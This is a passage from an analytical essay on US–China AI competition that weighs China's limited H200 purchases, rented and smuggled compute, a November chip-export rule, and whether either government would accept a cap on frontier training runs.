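China has also been reluctant to buy American chips even when it is allowed to. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. By November 2026, Bessent said, Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Bessent has reason to play down the sales, since some members of Congress oppose them. If he is right, China is turning down one of the quickest ways to narrow the gap in compute.

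China's choice to buy fewer H200s than it could makes sense for a state that expects competition to last into the 2030s, because every H200 in a Chinese data centre is a sale that Huawei did not make, and Washington could stop the supply at any time. A state that expected a decisive race to end in two or three years would buy every chip it could get.

Chinese companies have been less patient than their government. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggling. Renting gives developers access to the best American chips without giving Nvidia a lasting place in the Chinese market, so Beijing can tolerate the practice while supporting Huawei.

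Washington moved against this practice on 16 November with a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If enforcement were perfect and China lost both the rented and the smuggled chips, it would have about 60% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and a ratio of 10 to 1 that counted those chips as Chinese would become about 17 to 1. With compute growing fourfold a year, as in the earlier formula, this would add a little over four months to the lag. Actual enforcement will be imperfect, so the effect will be smaller.

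Open-weight releases are harder to interpret. A state that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world should be wary of letting its companies give away their best models. But the United States learns little from a model half a year behind its own, so China gives up less by releasing its models than the leader would. The releases also attract users abroad. The companies make most of these decisions for commercial reasons, although Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. A government order to stop the releases would be stronger evidence of what the state believes.

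Beijing's domestic policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This fits Mueller's description of a fast follower.

A country that relies on wide use of AI, rather than on reaching the frontier first, would lose little from a cap on the largest training runs, and might even benefit if the cap slowed the leader. A cap on the total number of chips would hurt it much more, since millions of workers using AI need a great deal of compute. If China really is following this strategy, it would find a limit on training easiest to accept, but it has never received an official offer of one.

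### What Washington has offered

American leaders have openly opposed a mutual limit on frontier AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump played down the need for his administration to step in and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. In Shenzhen, where Xi called for joint work on AI security risks, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

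Trump was not entirely consistent. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" once he was back in Washington. He has not said what these would be, but they are unlikely to include a cap on American companies' largest training runs, since he judges a regulation partly by what it would cost those companies.

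Bessent says competition has nothing to do with the military promise. But on AI in general he says "we must stay ahead", and he argues that American laboratories at the frontier are the country's best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. Anyone who accepts that argument will think a freeze or an equal ceiling weakens American defences, however well inspectors could verify it.

The American lead seems to make talks more likely and limits less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that he is ahead makes him more willing to approve discussions with China, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This fits the worked example, in which a leader that expected to win refused the limit. Such a leader can readily agree to talks because it gives up nothing by holding them.

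Trump has also suggested that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If Beijing believes him, it can expect better hardware without agreeing to limits, so it has less reason to agree to them. But China's experience of buying the H200 suggests that it may not take up the offer, or may not trust it.

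Beijing has not accepted a cap on training or compute, but this does not count as a refusal because Washington has not yet offered one. The Soviet Union, by contrast, turned down an American proposal for a freeze in 1964. American policy could change, since some members of Congress want much stricter treatment of AI companies. One, Yassamin Ansari, called in November for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

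### What China seems to expect

McGuire's conclusions from much of this record are nearly the opposite of those Rendall and colleagues draw. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel in the autumn of 2026, McGuire repeated his view that China still believes it can catch up. He thought the September summit might have achieved about as much as relations between the two countries allow. But he saw some use in a dialogue because it could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence.

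Rendall and colleagues see no Chinese race to superintelligence yet, and they want Washington to work on safety both alone and with Beijing. Their examples of American racing talk include a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

Both readings can explain why Beijing has not proposed a cap. On McGuire's account, China would not want to restrict itself while it might still catch up. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the government may not take superintelligence seriously enough to think of limiting it. China's demands for an end to chip controls also fit both readings, since a country that wanted AI only for its factories would still object to paying more for worse chips.

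The H200 orders are more useful evidence. They count against the idea that China is trying to catch up as quickly as possible, but not against the idea that it expects to catch up slowly. That second idea falls between the two accounts. China could believe that it will catch up in the 2030s through its own industry, and that nothing irreversible will happen before then. A government with those beliefs would be relaxed about talks, stubborn about export controls and uninterested in a freeze, which describes Beijing's conduct fairly well.

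China might also be talking about cooperation and cheap open models while preparing a secret project, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Anthropic's report that Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models is consistent with this, but also with ordinary commercial caution. Turning down H200s to hide a secret project would set the project back, because it would need chips more than anything else. The setback would be smaller if the project could use rented and smuggled chips, but the November rule was meant to make those harder to get.

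China's response to an actual American offer would be much better evidence for choosing between the two readings than further study of Chinese speeches. If Washington proposed a verified cap on the largest training runs, set above anything China could train in the next year or two, a China that was not racing would give up little by accepting. McGuire would expect China to refuse or to ask for chips in return.

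A second test is how China responds to pressure, and that test has only just begun. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had already said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Five days after the meeting, it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, keeping its side of the trade truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient but still had many options. China's response to the tighter restrictions on compute has so far been a threat and a small trade concession, with no proposal to limit AI.
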